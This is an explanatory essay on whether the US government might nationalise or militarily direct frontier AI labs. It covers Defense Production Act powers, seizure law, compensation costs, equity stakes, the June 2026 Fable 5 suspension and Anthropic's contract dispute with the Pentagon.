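# Military control of advanced AI and whether other countries would follow a US nationalisation

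## What nationalisation and military control of AI mean

Nationalisation means that the state takes ownership of a company or an industry, with or without the owners' consent. Governments have done this to railways, coal mines and banks. Since about 2024, people in Washington and in the AI industry have argued over whether the United States might nationalise the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence, and whether its armed forces should then direct them. These few companies, known as frontier labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

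In December 2026 the leading American AI labs are still privately owned, but over the year the government has gained considerable influence over what they do, mostly without passing laws or buying shares. The dictionary definition of nationalisation therefore covers only a small part of the subject, and it helps to start with what a government might want.

### What a state would want from a frontier lab

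The most portable asset is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model, and copying the weights costs almost nothing. A government might want the weights on its own secure machines. It might also want to be sure that no rival has them, which is harder. This becomes impossible once a company has released the weights for anyone to download, as with open-weight models.

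Training and running a model also take compute, meaning chips and data centres. The newsletter writer jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, likens the labs to heavy industry because they control land, grid capacity and gas turbines as well as computers. But the labs also rely on a few very large cloud companies for training, deployment and security monitoring, so a government that seized a lab would not automatically get all the computers it uses. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay in the Cairo Review, treats this dependence as a source of power in its own right.

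The government would not get the staff either, because they can resign. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) describes a scenario in which China and Saudi Arabia hire away hundreds of top researchers in 2027 with salaries in the tens of millions of dollars. The US government responds by restricting where key researchers may work and travel, and by posting permanent officials inside the labs to identify them, but it does not acquire any company. A government can similarly classify research secrets, the methods that make one lab's models better than another's, while the lab still owns them.

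The last form of control is deciding whether to release a model, and to whom. This is the control the US government took in June 2026. On 12 June it sent Anthropic an export-control order barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of a model released three days earlier. Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complied, but in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) it disputed that the finding justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day. For eighteen days, officials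 had decided whether the public could use a private company's main product, without any change in who owned the company.

A government can also own part of a lab without controlling it. If it held five per cent of the lab's ordinary shares, it would have very little say in decisions. But with a single "golden share" carrying a veto over major decisions, it could block a sale or a release while owning almost none of the lab.

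### A ladder of control

The Cairo Review describes the likely American path as a three-stage escalation, with outright nationalisation, or state ownership, as a last resort beyond those stages.

In the weakest form of control, the state learns what the labs are building. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for steering industry in the national interest, to make developers report safety-test results and large computing clusters. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), appears less strict. Developers can choose to give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and the order explicitly states that it does not impose a mandatory licence.

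It is hard to tell how voluntary this is in practice. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives believed the government expected them to give it early access. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). By October it was still unpublished, and Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

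A licence would belong one level up, at conditional permission, where the state can refuse a particular training run, customer or release. The June suspension is the clearest case. Washington also asked OpenAI to confine its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). By mid-July, Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, described the administration as dictating which companies received new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

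The third rung is integration with defence and intelligence work, through classified development, government priority over chips and power, and secure sites for selected models. For example, the Cairo Review reports that Anthropic placed software engineers inside the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic-intelligence agency, to help with cyber operations against China. An agency that comes to depend on a model will want a guarantee that the supplier cannot withdraw it.

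The strongest form of control is government ownership, and the US government does not own any American frontier lab. The nearest precedent is the Trump administration's minority stake in the chipmaker Intel, which falls short of nationalisation. The Cairo Review reserves "hard nationalization" for a crisis, or for when weaker forms of control have failed to give the government what it wants. It predicts that the labs will end up resembling defence contractors, which are private firms with security clearances, reporting duties and an obligation to put the government first in an emergency.

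Cheng and Katzke reached a similar forecast two years earlier through a different analysis. They coined the phrase "soft nationalisation" for a process in which the government gains control piece by piece as its security worries grow. They describe thirteen sets of policy levers, each running from mild to severe, instead of the Cairo essay's single ladder. The levers for compute range from a duty to report chips to state ownership of the big clusters, and those for shareholdings range from a minority stake to a full buyout. A government picks a combination to suit the emergency. In their scenario for 2029, Washington responds to a Chinese breakthrough in drone swarms without buying anything. It puts its representatives on the labs' boards, requires security clearances, restricts the export of research and issues permits for advanced chips.

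The events of 2026 fit the levers better than the ladder, at least in their order, because the government did not move up one rung at a time. Within two weeks in June, the president signed the voluntary-access order, raised the idea of buying shares and let his officials pull a model from the market. According to press reports, the NSA was already using Mythos. The ladder is still useful as a rough measure of how much the state decides, but the top rung is a special case, since a five per cent shareholder decides less than an agency that can stop a release.

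The term "soft nationalisation" can be too broad, as a reader pointed out in a comment under the essay. The essay's list of levers includes ordinary government contracts and some kinds of inspection, which most regulated industries live with without anyone thinking the state has nationalised them. The authors agreed that the label does not fit the milder levers. It is safer to use the term only when the state has decisive influence over privately owned AI companies, through rules, contracts, access rights or pressure. Biden's reporting rule does not meet that definition, but the June suspension did for one company for eighteen days.

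Pressure is the hardest part of that definition to identify because it may leave no trace. A 2025 essay, *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, imagines a couple of officials visiting each lab, politely asking to follow its progress, and mentioning that nobody wants Congress involved. The author claims no expertise in government or law and offers this as a thought experiment, so it isn't evidence that this has happened. But it shows how a government could gain considerable influence that outsiders, including foreign governments, would have to guess at.

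Cheng and Katzke give three reasons to expect government control to stop short of outright ownership. Policymakers would fear losing the speed that comes from competition. The legal and practical obstacles are enormous, since several labs sit inside companies worth more than a trillion dollars and are part of those companies' business plans. And the government can get most of what it wants by easier means. I think the last reason is the strongest, and events in 2026 have supported it. The first depends on American politicians' reluctance, which looks weaker now than it did in 2024. All three would matter less to a government that was truly frightened of what the labs were about to build.

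### How the idea entered American debate

The modern discussion largely began in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*. The essay predicted that the labs would soon approach AGI (AI that matches humans at most mental work) and then superintelligence (AI that far exceeds them). Aschenbrenner argued that once officials grasped this, they would organise a government project modelled on the wartime Manhattan Project and draw the leading labs into it. The essay allowed for looser arrangements, such as defence contracts or voluntary agreements, but mostly concerned a centralised programme. Cheng and Katzke wrote partly in reply to the essay.

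That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on China, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI. In May 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) treated a "US National Project" as one of four standard scenarios for the future of AI and described it as very dangerous. Up to this point, nearly everyone discussing the idea was thinking about a race with China.

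In 2026 more people began discussing government control of AI, and for more reasons. At the start of the year, the Pentagon and Anthropic quarrelled publicly over the limits the company set on military use of its models. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentioned "potential nationalization" as a possible response to superintelligence. On 5 June, Trump said the government might take direct stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, noted that this was close to the position of Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Sanders's version a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

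The industry's response was less hostile than one might expect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that the leading AI companies each give five per cent of their equity to a US sovereign fund, according to a *Financial Times* story relayed by Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. These proposals all concerned money and influence, not a Manhattan Project. In August, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, went further and argued for full public ownership, so that the models would serve democratic values instead of profit. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called AI a weapon of mass destruction and concluded that oligarchs should not own it.

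### Military and civilian control

So one person who favours nationalising OpenAI may want something like a public utility, while another wants a weapons programme. Military control here means that a defence ministry, an armed service or a military intelligence agency owns AI development, or decides what the developers build, who may use it and for what. It is possible at any level of state involvement above simple reporting. A state that owned every lab in the country but ran them through its science ministry could have no military control of AI.

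American practice in 2026 mixes the two. Under the June order, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting civilian officials and on the basis of classified tests. But the Commerce Department lifted the controls on Fable 5, after its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards.

Which US agency controls an AI model affects how other countries respond, because the same skill at finding software flaws can be used for defence or attack. The June order directs the civilian cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to models with this skill, so that they can find and fix flaws in their own systems. This leaves a foreign government no worse off, and may even help it if the same software is used in its country. According to press reports cited by the Cairo Review, the NSA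 was using Mythos to find flaws in Chinese networks, presumably to attack them later. A foreign government that learns of such a threat has a reason to respond.

### What it would mean for another country to follow

A country follows the United States when it increases its control over AI because the United States did, and would not otherwise have done so. A country that nationalised its labs after the United States did, but would have done so anyway, would not have followed it.

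The second half of the definition matters because several governments could take control of AI independently. Barnett and Scher expect governments everywhere to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* compares AGI with nuclear weapons, arguing that states will want to control AGI once they recognise it as a route to power. On this view, the US and China could both tighten control in the same year because both had seen what the new models could do, without either following the other.

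Simply counting the takeovers that follow an American one could be badly misleading. Suppose, for illustration, that a state has a 60 per cent chance of taking over its leading lab in the next five years if Washington leaves the American labs alone, and a 70 per cent chance if Washington seizes them. Suppose also that an American seizure never deters a state from taking over its own lab. Then six out of every seven takeovers that followed an American one would have happened anyway, and attributing all seven to the American example would overstate its influence sevenfold.

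A country follows a US nationalisation if it tightens control of AI at home because of the takeover. A government that did so because an American model alarmed it would not be following, since it would have acted whoever owned the lab. The method need not be the same. A state that responded to an American seizure with stricter licensing of its own private labs would have followed, even if it bought no shares in them.

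Timing helps to separate these cases. Plans that predate the American move cannot be a response to it, and China was already directing nominally private firms through planning, licensing and party channels, a practice usually called state steering. Stated reasons are weaker evidence, because a government that wants more power over its companies has an incentive to blame the United States. The most informative comparison would be between states that face the same technology but have different reasons to care who in Washington controls it.

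The Cairo Review argues that the biggest danger is each side mistaking the other's softer measures for hard militarisation. It reports that Chinese analysts already take the presence of Anthropic's engineers at the NSA as proof that Washington will override a lab's scruples. A rival might therefore respond to an American takeover that has not happened. That can still count as following, as long as the rival was misreading a real increase in American control.

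## How the US government could take over or buy into an AI company

The US government would need a new act of Congress or a willing seller to take ownership of a private AI company, because no American law lets the president nationalise one by order. Presidents do have narrower powers, but Congress wrote most of them for the factories of the Second World War and the Korean War, and they are an awkward fit for a business whose main asset is a computer file. An administration could use them to get priority access to a lab's products or to occupy a building temporarily.

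### Orders a company has to accept

Officials and campaigners mention the Defense Production Act more often than any other law. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, remarks that a truly socialist president would benefit from reading it carefully. Grabow (2026), writing from a libertarian perspective in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have made it a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy.

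The Defense Production Act's main instrument is the rated order. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president can require businesses to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work when the president thinks national defence calls for it. An official gives the contract a priority rating, which passes down to the supplier's own suppliers. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), a rule due for publication on 4 December, sets up this procedure for energy. Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026) reports that companies must accept rated orders under the rule, with some exceptions, and that wilful violations are a crime. The Act's own maximum penalty is only a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, but a court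 can also order the company to comply.

If the Pentagon placed a rated order under the Defense Production Act for six months of access to a frontier model, the lab would have to serve it before commercial customers. The Act would protect the lab from damages if it broke other contracts to do so. But the Pentagon would still be buying something the lab already sells. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a rated order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Labs sell access to their best models but keep the weights, so the rules might let them refuse an order for the weights. Their lawyers would also argue that limits on how customers may use a model are part of the regular terms. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Act in early 2026, but no court has ruled on that argument.

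The Act also covers allocation, in which the government decides who gets a material, a service or the use of a facility. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its defence needs in any other way without seriously disrupting that market. Advanced chips fit these criteria much better than a trained model, which is hardly scarce because it is so easy to copy. An administration that wanted to deprive one lab of compute and supply another, or to gather compute for its own project, could do more with an allocation order for chips than with any order for software.

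Officials can also use the Act to demand information, as they did for Biden's reporting rule. They often use this power for routine work. In November 2026, for example, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on the obstacles to 3D printing for defence, which Newsroom America categorises as a use of the Act. This power lets the government learn more about an industry but gives it no extra say in how the industry is run.

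A less familiar provision of the Defense Production Act lets competitors coordinate, with some protection from antitrust law, once the president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. Trump made that finding on 11 June 2026 in a memorandum to Hegseth about weapons production, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. A similar finding for AI could allow rival labs to pool chips or security research at the government's request without any change in ownership.

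Most of the Act is temporary and was due to expire on 30 September 2026. In August, the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the date to 11 December. The Congressional Record's *Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027* shows that the bill still had a division of such extensions when it reached the House. Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. If the final text kept the draft's date, most of the Act will lapse on 11 December unless Congress renews it again.

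A lapse in the Defense Production Act would cause the government only limited trouble. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past forty years, the latest in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts but can arguably keep placing rated orders under contracts that already carry a rating, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The Act's provision on voluntary agreements does not expire with the rest.

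Congress may also narrow the Act. A bill that the House financial services committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April would confine priority orders and allocation to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. It would also limit control over the civilian distribution of a material to one year, with an extension of up to 180 days. The Congressional Research Service noted that the bill had no Senate companion by mid-August. The time limit looks like the more serious restriction, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves and a determined one could easily meet the emergency condition.

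None of this lets the government take a company. The part of the original Act that came closest was a title on requisitioning property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense points out. So Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, is too optimistic about the law in calling the Act a possible "lever of victory" for taking the AI companies from their owners without payment.

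### Seizing a plant that refuses

Two other statutes do let the government occupy a factory. One is section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, the military draft law, which applies in peacetime. The government can place a compulsory order with a company able to produce an article or material if the president decides that national security requires its prompt delivery and Congress has already authorised buying it exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme. If the company refuses the order or fails to fill it as instructed, the president may take immediate possession of its plant and have a government agency run it.

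The second statute, in the part of the US Code that governs the armed forces, gives a similar power over any plant that can make arms or other necessary military supplies, but only in wartime or when war is imminent. Under either law the government must pay for what it takes, including a fair rent for the plant, and the owner keeps title to it.

The draft law would be difficult to use on a frontier lab. It covers only products that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces, which plainly excludes a chatbot with hundreds of millions of civilian users. A classified military version might qualify, but a judge would still have to accept that model weights are an "article" or "material", which no court has decided. The law also applies only to facilities that belong to the company that refused the government's order, and a lab may train and run its models in a cloud company's data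 centres. The government would then have to send the cloud company a separate order and wait for it to refuse too.

Taking over an AI lab might also gain the government less than taking over a plant did in the 1940s. The Roosevelt and Truman administrations took over dozens of plants under earlier versions of these powers, usually to end a labour dispute, and the machinery stayed in place. An AI lab depends on its researchers, who could leave after a takeover because neither statute requires them to stay.

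### Keeping private inventions secret

A government may care less about running a lab than about stopping its methods from spreading. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 was meant to stop that kind of spread. When someone applies for an American patent, the patent office can show the application to the Pentagon and other defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, and the agency can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who discloses the invention can lose the patent claim and go to prison for up to two years. Inventors can claim compensation for damage caused by a secrecy order.

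The Act has little power over a company that is already secretive, because the procedure starts with a patent application and a lab can choose not to file one. Labs can protect their most valuable training methods by not disclosing them, and they hold the weights of their closed models as trade secrets.

Under the ordinary classification rules, set by a 2009 executive order, officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. They could therefore classify work that a lab does under a defence contract, but not a method that its researchers invented with private money.

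Nuclear weapons are the exception in American law. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing them is restricted from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Congress could write a similar rule for AI. It would be a drastic step, because the restricted information would extend beyond a few weapons laboratories to university researchers, start-ups and open-source developers working on closely related problems. But the government would control the knowledge without buying anything. The rule would also be very noticeable abroad, since foreign staff and research partners would be the first to lose access.

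### What happened when Truman took the steel mills

A president might ignore all these conditions and rely on the powers of the office. Harry Truman tried this in April 1952. Steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, and he ordered the secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the company presidents to keep running them as managers for the United States. The owners complied and sued.

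In *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three, 55 days after the order. Justice Hugo Black's opinion held that a president's power must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that this order rested on neither. Truman might have tried two seizure statutes, the draft law and the requisition title of the Defense Production Act. His lawyers conceded that he had not met their conditions, and complained that the Defense Production Act's procedure was too slow for the crisis.

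Judges today more often quote a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. Jackson argued that a president's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's permission, doubtful when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against Congress's wishes. Truman fell into the weakest category because Congress had considered and rejected a general presidential power to seize plants in labour disputes in 1947. A president who seized OpenAI by decree would probably be in a weaker legal position than Truman, since Congress dropped the requisition title the year after the ruling.

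The case gives a lab strong protection for its buildings but weaker protection for its model weights. A judge can return a steel mill in roughly its original condition, but within 55 days officials could have copied a model many times and started using it on classified networks. A court could order them to delete the copies, but the company would have to trust that they had found them all.

Congress can solve the president's legal problem by passing a law, and a few senators have mentioned nationalisation in proposed legislation. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme for advanced AI in the Department of Energy. The programme would, among other tasks, draw up options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case superintelligence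 seems likely to arise. Marsha Blackburn's 2026 draft has similar language.

These bills would ask officials to write down options, but would not themselves nationalise anything. Congress would need to pass another law before anyone could carry out the most drastic options. The testing programme would have a more immediate effect, because developers could not deploy an advanced system without complying and would have to hand over material on request, which could include code and model weights. Neither proposal has become law, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

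Because a takeover would need a statute, Congress would argue about it in public for weeks, except in a war or a panic, and other governments would have time to prepare. They could well start responding during the debate, even if it never produced a law.

### What a takeover would cost

Even with a statute, the government would have to pay the owners. The Fifth Amendment forbids taking private property for public use without just compensation, which courts normally measure as the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the day of the taking. The government may take the property first and pay later if the owner has a reliable way to claim the money. Ackerman wants the owners to get nothing, and is alarmed by how much France paid for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s. Denying compensation would require amending the Constitution or persuading the courts to read it very differently.

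Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in a funding round that closed in March 2026, and Anthropic at $380 billion in February. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also bought xAI in February, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. The Pentagon's regular appropriation for the 2026 fiscal year was about $840 billion, and a stopgap law holds most federal programmes at that year's level until 11 December, according to GovConWire. At those valuations, buying OpenAI would cost slightly more than the Pentagon's regular budget for a year. Anthropic would cost between five and six months of that budget, and xAI about three and a half. All three together would cost $1.48 trillion, or about 21 months of the budget.

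These prices date from early 2026, but a court would use the value at the time of the seizure. Every extra $100 billion would add the equivalent of about six weeks of Pentagon spending. In practice, Congress would borrow the money rather than take it from the defence budget, and the Treasury would get companies that might be worth what it paid. But no existing budget line could cover the purchase. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion in total Defense Production Act funding for the 2027 fiscal year, which would buy less than four per cent of OpenAI at the March price.

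The government would pay far less if the military only wanted a copy of a model. The company would keep its weights, staff and customers, so its loss would be limited to the sales and secrecy it lost because of the government's copy. The government would still have to pay for the copy, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property under the Fifth Amendment. It would also have to pay for temporary control. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, and the Court later decided that the owners could claim for lost customers as well as rent on the building. A lab that spent a year working only for the Pentagon could likewise claim for the loss of millions of subscribers.

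Timing would affect the price too. In September 2008 the US government took 79.9 per cent of the insurer AIG in return for an $85 billion rescue loan. Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue for public ownership in a similar situation, when investors have lost faith in the labs and the shares are cheap. A lab in that position might agree to a deal voluntarily, and then no judge would need to set a price.

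### Buying shares

The Trump administration has shown much more interest in buying into companies than in seizing them. Washington holds shares in 40 companies, according to Klaassen (2026) in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Lawfare, 19 November). It acquired these stakes in a little over a year, in industries it considers strategic, including chips, critical minerals, quantum computing and nuclear energy.

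In August 2025 the US government bought 433 million shares in Intel, or 9.9 per cent of the company, and became its largest single shareholder. Much of the $8.9 billion price came from grants that the government had promised Intel but not yet paid under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to subsidise chip factories. The administration used the same method again in May 2026, when the Commerce Department agreed to give $2.013 billion in grants to IBM, GlobalFoundries and seven other companies working on quantum computing in exchange for shares. GlobalFoundries reportedly planned to hand over about one per cent of its stock (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*).

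In June, Trump told reporters on Air Force One about an arrangement with AI companies in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies". According to Deutscher, who cites other news reports, White House officials had been discussing the plan with Sam Altman for more than a year. OpenAI would donate shares to a public investment fund, and the returns might go to American households as a dividend. The size of the stakes was still undecided.

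A few days before, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a much bigger measure, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. It would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in stock instead of cash (Buntz, 2026, *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*). Calling the transfer a tax is legally clever because the government owes no compensation for an ordinary tax. The companies would surely argue in court that taking half of three named firms is actually a seizure. They might well have a point, since a tax on so few companies looks little like the general taxes that courts normally leave to Congress.

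Six months later, the government holds no stake in any frontier lab. Sanders's bill is not law, and the administration has not published terms for its partnership. A donation would be easier to arrange than a tax, but the president could not mail dividends to households on his own, because the Constitution bars spending money from the Treasury unless Congress has appropriated it. Congress would also have to approve buying a whole lab and running it as a federal agency, since a separate law bars agencies from acquiring a corporation for that purpose without specific permission.

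The Pentagon's own buying power is also limited. The Defense Production Act lets the government make purchases and pay subsidies to expand defence production, but spending more than $50 million on one industrial shortfall normally takes an act of Congress. At the March valuation, $50 million would buy about 0.006% of OpenAI. The House bill would remove the need for an act of Congress and set rules for equity investments. It would also let the Act's fund carry up to $2 billion in uncommitted money from one year to the next, up from $750 million. That would be enough to buy a useful stake in a mining company, but not a noticeable share of a frontier lab.

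### What the shares would let the government decide

Klaassen calls the new holdings bids for control, unlike past rescues. The Intel agreement is a weak example. It gave the government no board seat or special right to information, and the government promised to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. It did get a warrant to buy another five per cent if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip-making business. The government might still have influence because Intel's managers know what the president could do to them if he were displeased, though he could do most of that even if the government owned no shares.

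When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the US government received one "golden share" at no cost. The share lets the president block certain decisions, including moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh or moving production and jobs abroad, and carries the right to appoint one director. An AI lab could issue the government a similar share, with a veto over foreign sales, releasing model weights or turning down defence work.

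Ordinary stock might give its holder especially little control over the AI labs because of how their founders set them up. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation kept the power to appoint the company's board. Anthropic created a trust whose special shares elect a majority of the company's directors. Even Sanders's 50 per cent stake, if it came as ordinary voting shares, would let its holder block any resolution that needed a majority but not pass one alone. The holder also could not choose the board unless Congress or the companies changed those arrangements.

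Whether the military would get a say depends on who holds the shares. The Commerce Department made the Intel deal, but in July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in the rare-earth miner MP Materials, which made it the company's largest shareholder. The secretary of defence also manages the Defense Production Act's fund, although the Congressional Research Service describes this as mainly an accounting job. The fund that OpenAI and the White House have discussed would be civilian and pay dividends, and nothing in the reported plans gives the armed forces a vote. The Pentagon would have more influence over what a lab builds as a large customer than as a small shareholder.

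### The argument over public ownership

Senator Sanders's case for public ownership is mostly about money. He argues that AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge, so humanity should share in the wealth it produces. That is a reasonable argument for collecting some of the profits but a weaker one for owning shares, since a government can collect profits through taxes without having a vote on which model to release.

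Ackerman's case for a public takeover is about power much more than money. Ackerman calls AI a weapon that oligarchs should not own, objects that the labs are embedding themselves in the security state, and treats a takeover as a matter of sovereignty. In support, Ackerman quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. If that estimate is even roughly right, a dividend would be an inadequate response, and someone other than the shareholders should be able to stop the work. But Ackerman proposes using a defence law, which could leave the Pentagon with more control over AI than it has now. Ackerman therefore needs to explain how a public takeover would avoid strengthening the labs' ties with the security state.

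In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues against outright ownership, equity stakes and profit-sharing deals. Thierer thinks all three rest on the mistaken belief that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. In this view, competition shows which ideas work because companies can try them and fail. If the state is a part-owner, officials have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches should go ahead, and Thierer expects them to choose less well than markets would. Thierer also worries about free speech, and would rather deal with AI's problems through broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

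This objection is much stronger against a government that runs a lab than against one that holds a five per cent stake and votes with the board. It is also weaker if the main danger is catastrophic, because trial and error, though useful for developing products, is a bad way to find out that a model can help someone build a bioweapon. General rules could in principle handle that danger without changing who owns the company, as Thierer suggests. Those rules would need to include a power to stop a release, which the most committed defenders of free markets may dislike almost as much as government ownership.

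Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, objected on commercial grounds when Trump floated the idea. According to Buntz, he predicted that foreign customers would stop trusting an American AI company that the US government partly owned, much as Americans distrust the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. If so, even a passive stake without voting rights could push other countries towards suppliers of their own.

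Part-ownership would also create a conflict of interest that neither camp says much about. The government would profit from a lab's sales while deciding whether its products are safe to sell. The officials whose order took Fable 5 off the market in June had no financial interest in it. If a public fund had owned half of Anthropic and households had been expecting a dividend, the eighteen days Fable 5 was off the market would have cost voters money.

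## How the Pentagon directs AI companies it does not own

The Pentagon owns no part of any frontier lab, but as a customer it can influence what the labs allow. It gains this influence in stages. First, a model passes security vetting and enters classified networks. Analysts, soldiers and contractors then build it into their work until it is hard to remove. When the military and the company later disagree about what the military may do with the model, officials try to settle the dispute with powers that no ordinary customer has. Anthropic went through these stages between 2024 and 2026, and its lawsuits made many of the details public.

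### How the military came to depend on Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the relationship grew. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. From March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

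Contractors spread Claude further by building it into their own products. The data company Palantir included it in the Maven Smart System, a command platform that helps the armed forces sort intelligence and choose targets. A military unit could therefore depend on Claude without ever having bought anything from Anthropic.

Claude Gov came with contractual limits on its use, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not read the Pentagon's prompts, so it would probably never have found out if an officer had broken the rules. It also could not alter or switch off a model after delivering it.

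### The two uses Anthropic refused

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but still barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, meaning attacks in which a machine chooses whom to kill.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, an objection that better models might one day remove. On surveillance, he argued that Congress had not written the existing laws with AI in mind. A promise to obey those laws would therefore not have answered his concern. An American agency can, for example, buy commercial records of people's movements without a warrant. Human staff could not study millions of these records, but a model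 could turn them into a profile of each person.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, thought a private company should not set the military's rules. This is a serious argument in a democracy, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Michael also worried about emergencies. By his account, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December that the Pentagon could call them whenever it needed an exception to one of the bans. That would have loosened the policy, but calling a supplier for permission during a battle would be impractical.

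Anthropic and the Pentagon trusted each other even less after 3 January 2026, when US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the operation. Michael wrote that this made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software running. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

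### Hegseth's ultimatum

On 9 January Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the language. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin of the California court later pointed out that the threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

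Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

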